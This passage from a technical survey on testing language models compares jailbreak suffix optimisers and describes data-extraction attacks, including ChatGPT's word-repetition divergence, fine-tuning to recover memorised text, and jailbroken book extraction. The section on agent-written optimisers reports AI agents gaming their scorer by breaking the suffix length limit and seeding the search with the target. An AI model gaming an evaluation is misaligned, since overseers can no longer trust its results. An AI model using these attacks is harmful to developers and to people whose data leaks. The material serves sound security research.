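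In this test, RAL needed the probability of every token in the target opening, including tokens the model would not have chosen. That is grey-box access under the definitions used here, although Ben-Tov and Sharif call RAL a black-box method. Few paid interfaces provide these probabilities.

The ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by jailbreak success, and 0.94 with a ranking on a different task, in which the optimisers made planted passages appear in search results. At a thirtieth of the budget, the correlation with the full-budget ranking fell to 0.58. Searches that build a trigger one token at a time did better at small budgets, then stopped improving. The overall winner may therefore not be the best choice for a tester with little computation.

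Running time is a poor substitute for counting operations when comparing search methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG took about 60 minutes to run 500 steps, while a popular existing version took about 149 minutes to run the same number and reached about the same loss. A new method could therefore look more than twice as fast just because its code was more efficient.

### Targets and templates matter more

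Ben-Tov and Sharif then kept the optimiser constant and varied the rest of the attack. They used MAC on Gemma 3 12B to optimise each suffix for a single instruction, then tested the suffixes on 100 new instructions. They measured universality by the average StrongREJECT-style score on the new instructions.

Changing the loss gave no consistent gain. One modified loss rewarded attention to the suffix. This had nearly doubled universality on Gemma 2 in the earlier study by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif. On Gemma 3 it did slightly worse than the standard loss, although it helped when the search used ten instructions at once.

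Better target responses helped more. The researchers disabled refusals in a version of the model, let it answer the request, and used the start of its answer as the target. This raised median universality by more than 1.5 times. The usual target is an opening sentence that someone else wrote, and the model may never naturally begin that way. The start of an answer from a close copy of the model is easier to elicit and more likely to lead into a real response.

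A hand-written template from an earlier attack helped more than any other change, and little of its success came from optimisation. The template scored 72% with twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimised trigger, while a bare request followed by the same exclamation marks scored 2%. Optimisation added at most about 6 points to the template's score, and in two of the tests with several instructions the optimised versions did worse than the template alone.

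This comparison used only one model, but it shows how easily researchers can credit the wrong component. If they test a new optimiser and a new template together against plain GCG, most of the gain may come from the template. They also need to test the template without optimisation, and to run GCG with the same template and target.

### Two claims from 2026

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes both the loss and the choice of tokens. The loss first penalises refusals that follow the affirmative opening. Once the model reliably produces the opening, the loss penalises the model's current unhelpful continuation so that the search moves on to others.

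The new token rule separates direction from distance. The usual estimate can favour a distant token that lies well off the direction in which the loss falls fastest. TAO-Attack first shortlists tokens by the cosine of the angle between the proposed move and that direction:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{-g^\top (e' - e)}{\|g\|\,\|e' - e\|}$$

In the earlier example, with a current embedding of $(1, 0)$ and a gradient of $(0.5, -1)$, the candidates $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ tied, although the first lowered the loss and the second raised it considerably. Their cosines are 0.89 and 0.45, so the new rule correctly ranks $(1, 1)$ higher. It still ranks $(0, 1)$ first, with a cosine of 0.95, even though that swap left the loss unchanged.

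In a test of the components, GCG succeeded on 55% of requests when its target made the model describe its own answer as harmful. The new token rule raised this to 65%. Success rose to 100% when the researchers both removed the wording about harm and added the first part of the new loss, so the 35-point gain can't be credited to the loss alone. One suffix transferred from Vicuna reached 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG, but no more than 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

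Xiao and colleagues kept the same optimiser but divided its steps differently. Their breadth-oriented search replaces one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. It chooses suffixes partly by their loss on the hardest half of the requests, because a suffix with a good average loss can still do badly on some requests. With this search, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

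Restarts are a sensible way to reduce the effect of luck in single runs, but the reported drop in search time, from 471 to 195 minutes, is hard to explain. Both versions took 500 steps with the same number of candidates. Splitting those steps into shorter searches would not save that time by itself, though running the searches in parallel or using different code could.

### Search algorithms written by AI agents

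*Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote the optimisers. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of 33 published methods and a program that scored new methods with a fixed amount of computation. It repeatedly proposed an algorithm, implemented it and read the score.

In the main test, each algorithm had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output ten random tokens. The researchers chose random targets because an algorithm can't succeed on them by exploiting the meaning of the text or the model's tendency to say "Sure". They also tuned 25 of the older methods for 100 rounds each with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. The table gives the average loss on new targets over five models.

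| Method | Published settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG, another GCG variant | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO-Attack's token rule, standard loss | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Best agent-written method | 1.85 | not tested |

Tuned GCG matched the untuned token rule from TAO-Attack exactly, so a comparison with GCG's original settings would have made the newer rule look better than it is. After tuning, the token rule did slightly worse on new targets, probably because Optuna had fitted the settings to one model and a few targets.

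The agent-written methods did better on average, but not on every model. On Llama-2-7B, the two best scored 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 3.05 for tuned GCG. On Gemma-2-2B, plain ADC beat them all. The agent-written methods had their largest advantages on Qwen-2.5-7B and on Llama-3-8B, which the agents had never worked on.

Most of the gains came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when the search got stuck. The best method merged two variants of ADC and added a gradient-rescaling technique from another paper. Continuous relaxation therefore did very well here, although GBDA and PEZ had trailed in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, which didn't include ADC.

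The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. When they started with only GCG and internet access, the best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Opus still found one published method online, so its result was not entirely its own invention.

Some agents also improved the score without improving the algorithm. A GPT-5.5 agent realised that the target would fit inside the suffix and started the search from a suffix that contained it. In one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and restarted from earlier solutions. Its changes lowered the training loss but didn't help on new targets, which is one reason to keep some targets hidden from whoever develops a search.

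The best methods also worked on a realistic task. They made a 70-billion-parameter model, trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text, output a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. In a separate experiment on an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, agent-written search methods succeeded on up to 80% of new requests, while no existing method reached 50%.

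### Which method for which question

The choice follows from what the tester wants to learn:

- To find out whether any short input makes an open-weight model produce an exact string, use a strong gradient search such as PAL or MAC, with several restarts. A recent continuous method is worth adding as a second attempt.
- To estimate how far an attacker with the weights could push a model's refusals, combine gradient search with good targets and a template, and report the template's result without optimisation.
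- To test a closed model that returns only text, use PAIR or TAP with a capable attacker, alongside random variants of the request. Random search over tokens becomes practical if the interface provides log-probabilities.
- To learn what ordinary users might come across, repeat the unmodified request and try known hand-written prompts before paying for a search.
- To test many model versions or many goals, consider a trained attacker, and check its prompts for variety.

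### Weak search or robust model

A low attack success rate may mean that the model resists or that the search was poor. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on only 36% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-4B, while PAIR succeeded on 98%. But they stopped GCG after ten steps of 128 candidates, so it tried only 1,280 suffixes, about 0.5% of the 256,000 in a run with GCG's original settings.

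The same short search also misleadingly suggested that additional safety training had made Qwen3-4B less safe. GCG's rate rose to 67% against the version with this training, whereas PAIR's rate fell from 98% to 75%.

A search that rewrites prompts can also fail where a gradient search succeeds. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests and TAP on 4%, while two gradient searches succeeded on all of them. A tester who used only PAIR would have judged Llama 2 robust, and one who used only a short GCG run would have judged Qwen3-4B robust. Testers should call a model robust only after methods from at least two unrelated families have failed.

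When a search fails and the loss is still high, the optimiser didn't reach its target, and more steps, restarts or a different method may help. If the loss has fallen but the model gives the affirmative opening and then refuses, the target was a poor stand-in for the behaviour, and a longer search for the same opening is unlikely to help.

The tester should also plot the success rate against the budget, since a curve that is still rising at the last step shows that the search ended too early. A flat curve doesn't show that there are no more working prompts to find, because the search may be stuck. To check that the search works at all, the tester can run the same program with the same settings on a model known to be vulnerable. Where possible, the tester can also repeat Carlini and colleagues' check on cases in which a working prompt certainly exists. If the model has an added defence, the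 search needs to account for it.

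## Extracting memorised training data from aligned models

A tester who has no target string has to collect a large amount of model output and check it against known documents to find memorised training text.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted memorised training data on a large scale, first from open models and then from ChatGPT. Their extended version, published in 2025, added experiments on fine-tuned models and Google's Gemini.

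### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

Let $\text{Gen}(p)$ be the model's output for a prompt $p$. A training example $x$ is extractably memorised if someone without the training set can construct a prompt such that

$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

Discoverable memorisation uses the same equation, but $p$ must be the text that precedes $x$ in the training data, so the tester needs some of that data.

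Suppose a model's training data contains a popular software licence. If a tester enters the first paragraph and the model continues with the second, the second paragraph is discoverably memorised. The licence is extractably memorised if the model starts reproducing it after the tester enters five unrelated words.

Nasr and colleagues count only exact copies of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, as memorised. To choose this length, they checked news articles written after the creation of RedPajama, a large public training set, for passages that also appear in it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discard repetitive output, such as long runs of spaces or lists of numbers. The rule misses near-copies and doesn't cover knowledge of facts, such as the capital of France.

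The two kinds of memorisation overlap only partly. The researchers compared the two tests on 16,647 training sequences for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with a public training set. Prompting with the true preceding text recovered 5,010 of them. Random prompts, which produced several hundred billion tokens of output, recovered 1,799 of those 5,010 and another 618 that the first test had missed. The first test may have missed these because it always took the most probable next token.

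### Searching nine terabytes of web text

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the internet and searched Google by hand for the text it produced. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, roughly 0.00001% of the training data. Tests that prompted models with the text preceding a passage in their training data suggested that models memorise about 1% of that data. Nasr and colleagues found that the estimates differed mainly because nobody had been able to check enough of the output, rather than because random prompts were a very poor way to extract memorised text.

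A 9-terabyte corpus, built by merging four public datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma), serves as a substitute for the secret training sets. If a 50-token passage of a model's output also appears in this corpus, the model very probably saw it in training.

Scanning the whole corpus for every passage would take far too long, so they used a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a text. Suppose the corpus is just the word "banana". Its suffixes are the pieces that run from each letter to the end. In alphabetical order, they are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The index stores only their starting positions, which are 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from zero.

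Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of some suffix. To look for "nan", the program compares it with a suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats until it reaches "nana". Searching nine trillion positions this way takes about 43 comparisons. The real index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

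This method gives a lower bound, because the models also trained on text outside the corpus. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them on the web, but the corpus contained only 70. The manual search also accepted near-copies, which may account for some of the difference. The corpus's content matters as well as its size. The researchers found more of ChatGPT's memorised text in the Pile, at 400 gigabytes, than in RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large.

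### Open models and GPT-3.5

Nasr and colleagues prompted each open model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. The table shows the share of output tokens that were part of a 50-token sequence copied from training data, and the number of different copied sequences they found. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | Memorised share of output | Distinct 50-token sequences |
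|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2.90 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2.93 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1.28 million |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.135% | 0.17 million |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.031% | 0.04 million |

RedPajama output memorised text nearly twice as often as LLaMA 65B but repeated itself more, so LLaMA output slightly more distinct memorised text. A report should therefore give both the rate of memorised output and the amount of distinct memorised text.

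The same snippets extracted almost no memorised text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the aligned model that the researchers tested as ChatGPT. When they asked it to write each snippet and continue from there, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a memorised sequence, a lower rate than for OPT 1.3B, a small and weak model. The rate was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. If the two GPT-3.5 models are of similar size, as the researchers presume, the chat model had probably memorised a lot of text that ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

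### Repeating a word until the model diverges

In July 2023, the researchers found that they could get much more memorised text by asking GPT-3.5 to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text, a change they call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from web pages. The rate of memorised output rose about 150-fold to roughly 3%, three times the rate of the instruct model.

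The 2023 preprint by Nasr and colleagues reports extracting "over 10,000" unique memorised examples with $200 of queries. The results section of the 2025 version gives 27,171 for the same $200, though its introduction still gives "more than 10,000". These figures are consistent, but it helps to cite the version when quoting one.

The longest extracted string, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred strings had more than 1,000. The model also produced complete poems, research paper abstracts, pieces of JavaScript and, in some outputs, real people's contact details. Sometimes it merged two memorised texts, such as the GPL and MIT software licences.

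The most effective repeated words produced over 100 times more memorised text than the least effective, and only single-token words worked. When asked to repeat a word of several tokens, the model either kept repeating it or declined to continue.

They measured this effect in the instruct model, whose interface returned token probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions.

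The attack worked much less well on other models. Nasr and colleagues spent $113 testing Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs were memorised, and they came from 23 documents. All 12 open models they tested also diverged (Pythia 1.4B 85.3% of the time, OPT 1.3B 32.3%), but hardly ever into memorised text. LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14% of cases, although it had reproduced nearly three million distinct memorised sequences when prompted with Wikipedia snippets. A failed divergence attack is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised little.

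The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The word-repetition prompt no longer worked by the time of the 2025 version, but the researchers warn that other prompts may still cause divergence.

### Why repetition causes divergence

An explanation has to account for both why the model stops repeating the word and why it then recites training text. The evidence about the first is much better.

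Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating a word many times has an effect similar to the special token that marks the end of a document. During pretraining, developers usually join many documents into one long sequence with this token between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the token and start afresh. A user can't type the token into ChatGPT, but a long run of identical words might put the model in a similar state.

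To test the idea, they examined LLaMA 7B, whose internal activations they could read. As a word repeated, the attention queries at its positions in the last layer became very similar to those of the token that marks the beginning of a text. Ordinary text didn't have this effect. Since similar queries there should lead to similar predictions, the model may continue as if it were starting a new document.

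*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the similarity to an early part of the network. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, making it what researchers call an attention sink. Its internal representation has an unusually large norm, or size. In Llama 2, the norm for a repeated word grows with each repetition until it approaches that of the first token, and the repeated words then become attention sinks too. The researchers support this account with ablations, in which they disable parts of the network, and they report similar patterns in other Llama models and in Mistral.

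This convincingly explains why those models diverge from the task. It may also explain why longer words failed on GPT-3.5, because their tokens alternate and no single token fills the sequence. However, nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-3.5 in the same way. The open models also rarely reproduce training data after they diverge, so divergence doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 does.

Nasr and colleagues can only guess why so much training data could be extracted from GPT-3.5. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for longer, since it is cheaper to run, and this can mean repeating the same data many times. The researchers tested models trained for different numbers of passes over subsets of a web dataset, and they could extract a larger share of the data after more passes. If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 this way, the model would have memorised more of its data. OpenAI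 hasn't published the training details needed to confirm this.

### Known strings that the chat model would not complete

GPT-3.5 had certainly memorised the extracted strings, so the researchers used the 1,000 longest to run the standard test for discoverable memorisation. They gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each string. It completed only 3.5% exactly and came within five tokens on another 4%.

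They then gave the same openings to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which completed 75% exactly, or 84% counting near-copies. Both models had evidently memorised the strings, most likely in pretraining.

The standard test would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages that the chat model had already recited. Nasr and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to both the base model and the aligned one. OpenAI had not released the base model of GPT-3.5, so outsiders could not test it.

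The researchers tested the instruct model on the longest strings that its sibling model had reproduced, which gave it a long opening to work from. The 75% therefore doesn't estimate how much of its training data the instruct model would complete.

### Fine-tuning a chat model to complete text again

Divergence gives the attacker little control over what the model outputs. For the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues tried a more direct method and trained the chat model to complete text as a base model does. OpenAI sold this further training, called fine-tuning, through its public interface. The researchers paid $3 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and $30 to fine-tune GPT-4, though GPT-4 required special research access.

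They prepared 1,000 training examples. In each one, the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a passage, and the assistant's reply was the whole passage. One version of the dataset used ordinary documents from The Pile, and the other used memorised strings from the divergence attack. They then gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 random Wikipedia snippets and counted the 50-token sequences in its output that appeared in the 9-terabyte corpus but not in the fine-tuning data.

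| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The figures are shares of output tokens. They can be compared with each other but not with the earlier results, because the same models recited more in this smaller test. The instruct model's rate, for example, was 2.48% in this test and 0.85% in the earlier one.

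The fine-tuned models were not just repeating their new training examples. After training on the extracted strings, GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token sequence from them, and GPT-4 produced 94 out of 195,382, all meaningless lists of letter pairs. The extracted strings may have worked better than ordinary documents because they taught the model to favour text it had memorised.

Fine-tuning restored only about a third of the memorised text that the chat version of Llama 2 had stopped producing, judging by the base version's rate of 4.11%. But the fine-tuning used strings extracted from GPT-3.5, and strings that Llama 2 itself had memorised might have worked better.

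Fine-tuning also lets an attacker target a particular document. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on longer openings, then tested it on extracted strings held out of the fine-tuning. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for over 75% of them, about the same rate as the instruct model in the earlier test. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4. Both rates are again lower bounds, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the books were in the training data.

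### Estimating how much remains

An extraction experiment ends when the budget runs out, usually while queries are still producing new memorised text. Nasr and colleagues therefore tried to estimate how much text they could extract with a larger budget.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark $N$ fish, return them, and later catch another $K$. If $L$ of these have marks, they estimate the population as $NK/L$. With 100 marked fish and a second catch of 50 that includes 10 marked ones, the estimate is 500. The method assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught. A language model emits some memorised strings far more often than others, so the common ones recur across samples and the method underestimates the total number of memorised strings.

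Good-Turing estimation doesn't assume equal chances. In its simplest form, the probability that the next memorised output is new is

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of memorised outputs so far and $N_1$ is the number of strings that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 memorised outputs include 600 strings that appeared only once, the next one has about a 60% chance of being new. In the attack on GPT-3.5, 93% of the distinct strings appeared once and 4% appeared twice, so roughly four in five further memorised outputs would have been new.

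To look further ahead, the researchers simulated the process. They drew the next output according to the estimated probabilities, updated the counts and repeated.

The simulation works well only with a lot of data. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, it predicted at least 3.6 million distinct memorised sequences, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The estimate became stable only after about 500 million memorised sequences, counting repeats.

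They had less than a thousandth as many outputs from GPT-3.5. The method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct sequences, but the researchers advise against relying on it. If GPT-3.5 behaved like GPT-Neo 6B as the output grew, the total would be in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This larger figure is only a rough guess because it depends on one comparison with a very different model.

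### Comparison with text the model never saw

A model can reproduce existing text without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) argues that testers should run the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen. A capable model reproduces some of that text too, because it predicts well or because the prompt gives the answer away.

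This check is especially important for optimised prompts. One method searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The search therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

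To decide whether a passage $s$ is memorised, they compare its score, usually the probability that the model generates it, with the scores of $N$ control passages $w_i$:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{score}(w_i) \geq \text{score}(s)\}|}{N + 1}$$

Suppose 49 of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the passage. Then $\hat{p}$ is 50/5,001, or just under 1%, and a tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can call the passage memorised. The guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the passages under test and no control was in the training data.

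They applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. They gave it 50-token openings from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training set and from 5,000 later ones. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction.

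With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The only false positive was a control that turned out to contain text from the training data. These results support the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used, at least for a base model continuing encyclopaedia articles.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each book with a later one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with a prequel published after the model's training. They removed quotations of older works from the later book, then found its most probable 50-token passage. The probability of that passage ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$ across pairs. Any passage in the older book with a higher probability counted as memorised. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

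Most of that text would never appear in practice. The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows that a passage with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. The diffusion models leaked less memorised personal information in their tests.

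Because so many memorised passages are impractical to extract, Cooper and colleagues propose a narrower definition of extractable memorisation. A passage must score above the threshold set by the comparison text, and a stated procedure must be almost certain to produce it within a stated number of queries. The 2023 definition set no query limit. With a limit of 100,000 queries, exact extraction would cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

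### Whole books from production models

Long extracts are stronger evidence of memorisation than 50-token passages because they are unlikely to match the training data by coincidence. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying more of the text.

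Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order and in long blocks. A program finds exact matches and joins neighbouring ones if only a few words differ between them. The program counts a joined block only if it contains at least 100 matching words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
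|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, while the other two needed a jailbreak first. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. Even 4.0% of this novel is about 3,200 words.

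The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening, as expected if the other results came from memorisation.

The results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different settings for each one and mostly report the best run. The books aren't typical either, since Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised most of the 13 heavily. Even so, recall was 10% or less in most experiments, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. Ahmed and colleagues informed the companies on 9 September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day waiting period ended.

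Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recovered book text using prompts that contained none of it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. In the main experiment, the training passages came only from novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books by 32 other writers and sampled 100 replies to each. The longest exact copies were more than 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced none longer than 26 words.

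Training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered memorised text about as well as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories recovered very little. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works when the text resembles what the model saw in pretraining. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B at different stages of training. The base model's replies covered up to 92.0% of a book's words. The instruction-tuned version's replies covered between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

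That measure counts any match of five words or more, far below the length at which Cooper and colleagues found many false positives. On average, the replies covered 48.5% of a book by an author outside the fine-tuning data, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, or roughly 3% of a book. A model given a detailed plot summary and 100 attempts will match some short phrases by chance. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by comparing books with replies about unrelated books, but summaries of novels published after the models' training would have been a closer control.

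The long matches are much stronger evidence, and for some books they cover much of the text. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in verbatim passages of at least 50 words.

Liu and colleagues also searched two web corpora, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the longest extracted passages. About 61% of the passages had no exact match in either corpus, rising to about 90% for those longer than 150 words. Ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation reduced the 90% to roughly 13%. Of the 81 test books, 80 were in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books. A tester who had searched only the web corpora for exact copies would have missed most of the memorised text.

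## Confirming that a model leaked real personal information

A model asked for an email address or phone number will usually write something in the right format, whether or not it is real. Counting every such string as a leak is the main error in tests for personal information. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small base model, 5,000 prompts ending in phrases such as "please send an email to". The model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 matched real addresses in the part of the training data that the researchers could check.

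Suppose a tester asks a model for the email address of Tilda Kettle, a fictional restorer of teapots, and gets a plausible reply. There are four possible explanations:

- **Invented.** The address has the right format but belongs to nobody, or by chance to a stranger.
- **Inferred from the prompt.** Many addresses consist of a first name, a full stop and a surname, so a model that has never seen Kettle's address can still get it right.
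- **Public and widely repeated.** The address is on Kettle's shop website and in dozens of trade directories, where anyone could find it.
- **Memorised from few documents.** The address appeared in one old forum post, which Kettle has since deleted.

Memorisation from only a few documents is usually the most serious case for privacy, because the model may reveal something that is otherwise hard to find. The explanations can also overlap, since a model may have memorised an address that it could have guessed anyway. The reply alone isn't enough to tell whether the model recalled the address or guessed it.

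### Checking a candidate

To tell these outcomes apart, a tester can work through four steps:

1. **Detect candidates.** A program searches the reply for strings in the format of an address or number. It should ignore the prompt, so that the model gets no credit for repeating what the tester typed. Simple patterns miss addresses that spell out "at" and "dot", and names have no fixed format, so a language model or a person has to look for those.
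2. **Match them to the training data.** The tester looks up each candidate in the training set or a substitute corpus, ignoring capitals in email addresses and punctuation in phone numbers. The tester should also count separate sources, because one message quoted in fifty replies gives fifty copies of the same signature.
3. **Test whether the name and the detail belong together.** A real phone number beside the wrong name exposes the number's owner but reveals nothing true about the person named. A match on a common name alone proves little, since it will appear somewhere in any large collection of web text.
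4. **Compare with a case in which the model could not know the answer.** As with memorised passages, the tester needs a control. This can be a model that never saw the data, or a set of people who were not in the original model's training data.

None of this requires calling a number or writing to an address, and the published report needs only totals.

### Two percentages for ChatGPT

Two published figures for the word-repetition attack on GPT-3.5 appear to conflict because they measure different things. For the 2023 preprint, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email and physical addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays, and looked up each candidate in their 9-terabyte corpus. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of all outputs and in 85.8% of the outputs that contained a candidate. About one output in five must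 therefore have contained something that looked like personal information.

In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues report that an automatic pattern-matching tool found a phone number or email address in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%. They do not report checking these details against the corpus, so some may be invented. The higher 2023 figure covers more kinds of information but counts only details found in the corpus. Because the two figures measure different things, the lower one does not correct the higher one or show that ChatGPT had begun to leak less.

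The 2025 version also contains an unrelated figure of 16.9%, the share of GPT-3.5's output tokens that came from memorised text after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 produced only four phone numbers or email addresses in 1,000 outputs, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 produced only two.

Neither percentage measures how many people had their information leaked. In the 2023 analysis, 16.9% of the outputs was about 2,500 outputs, but the preprint describes the personal information as belonging to "dozens of individuals". A tester should report how many different personal details the model revealed and, where possible, how many people they belonged to.

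The corpus check has a weakness too. Finding a string in nine terabytes of web text is good evidence of a leak if the string is a long, unusual email address, but poor evidence if it is a name. The 2023 analysis doesn't give separate results for each kind of information, so readers can't tell how much of the 16.9% comes from weak matches.

### Real addresses from an empty email

Makhlouf and colleagues had a better reference list. They tested seven base models trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the US energy company Enron. Their list contained 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appeared in both the original emails and the Pile's copy. They counted a candidate as verified only if it was on this list, so the counts leave out real details from elsewhere in the Pile.

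The simplest prompt was a blank email header, with lines such as "From", "To" and "Subject" left empty. GPT-J-6B was given 5,000 of these prompts in each of three runs with different random seeds. It wrote an average of 4,963 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, and 374 of them (7.5%) were verified.

Giving the model the first twelve words of real training emails raised the count of email addresses only to 413, so an attacker would gain few extra addresses from knowing the training text. The same real text more than doubled the number of verified phone numbers, from 76 with blank headers to 180.

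Larger models revealed more real addresses. Given blank headers, four Pythia models that differ only in size produced 1, 6, 88 and 263 verified addresses, from smallest to largest. The larger models also wrote more address-like strings overall, and the verified share of those strings rose from 0.3% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest.

The number of copies in the training data made the biggest difference. The table pools all 63 runs, covering seven models, three kinds of prompt and three seeds.

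| Times in training data | Email addresses | Recovered at least once | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Most of the recovered addresses had appeared many times, but this doesn't mean they were widely known. An address in an email signature is repeated in every message and quoted reply, so fifty copies may all come from one person's correspondence.

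These were base models with at most 6 billion parameters, and none had been trained to withhold personal information. The counts show what a model can retain from pretraining, but they aren't estimates of how much a current assistant would reveal.

### Details that the prompt gives away

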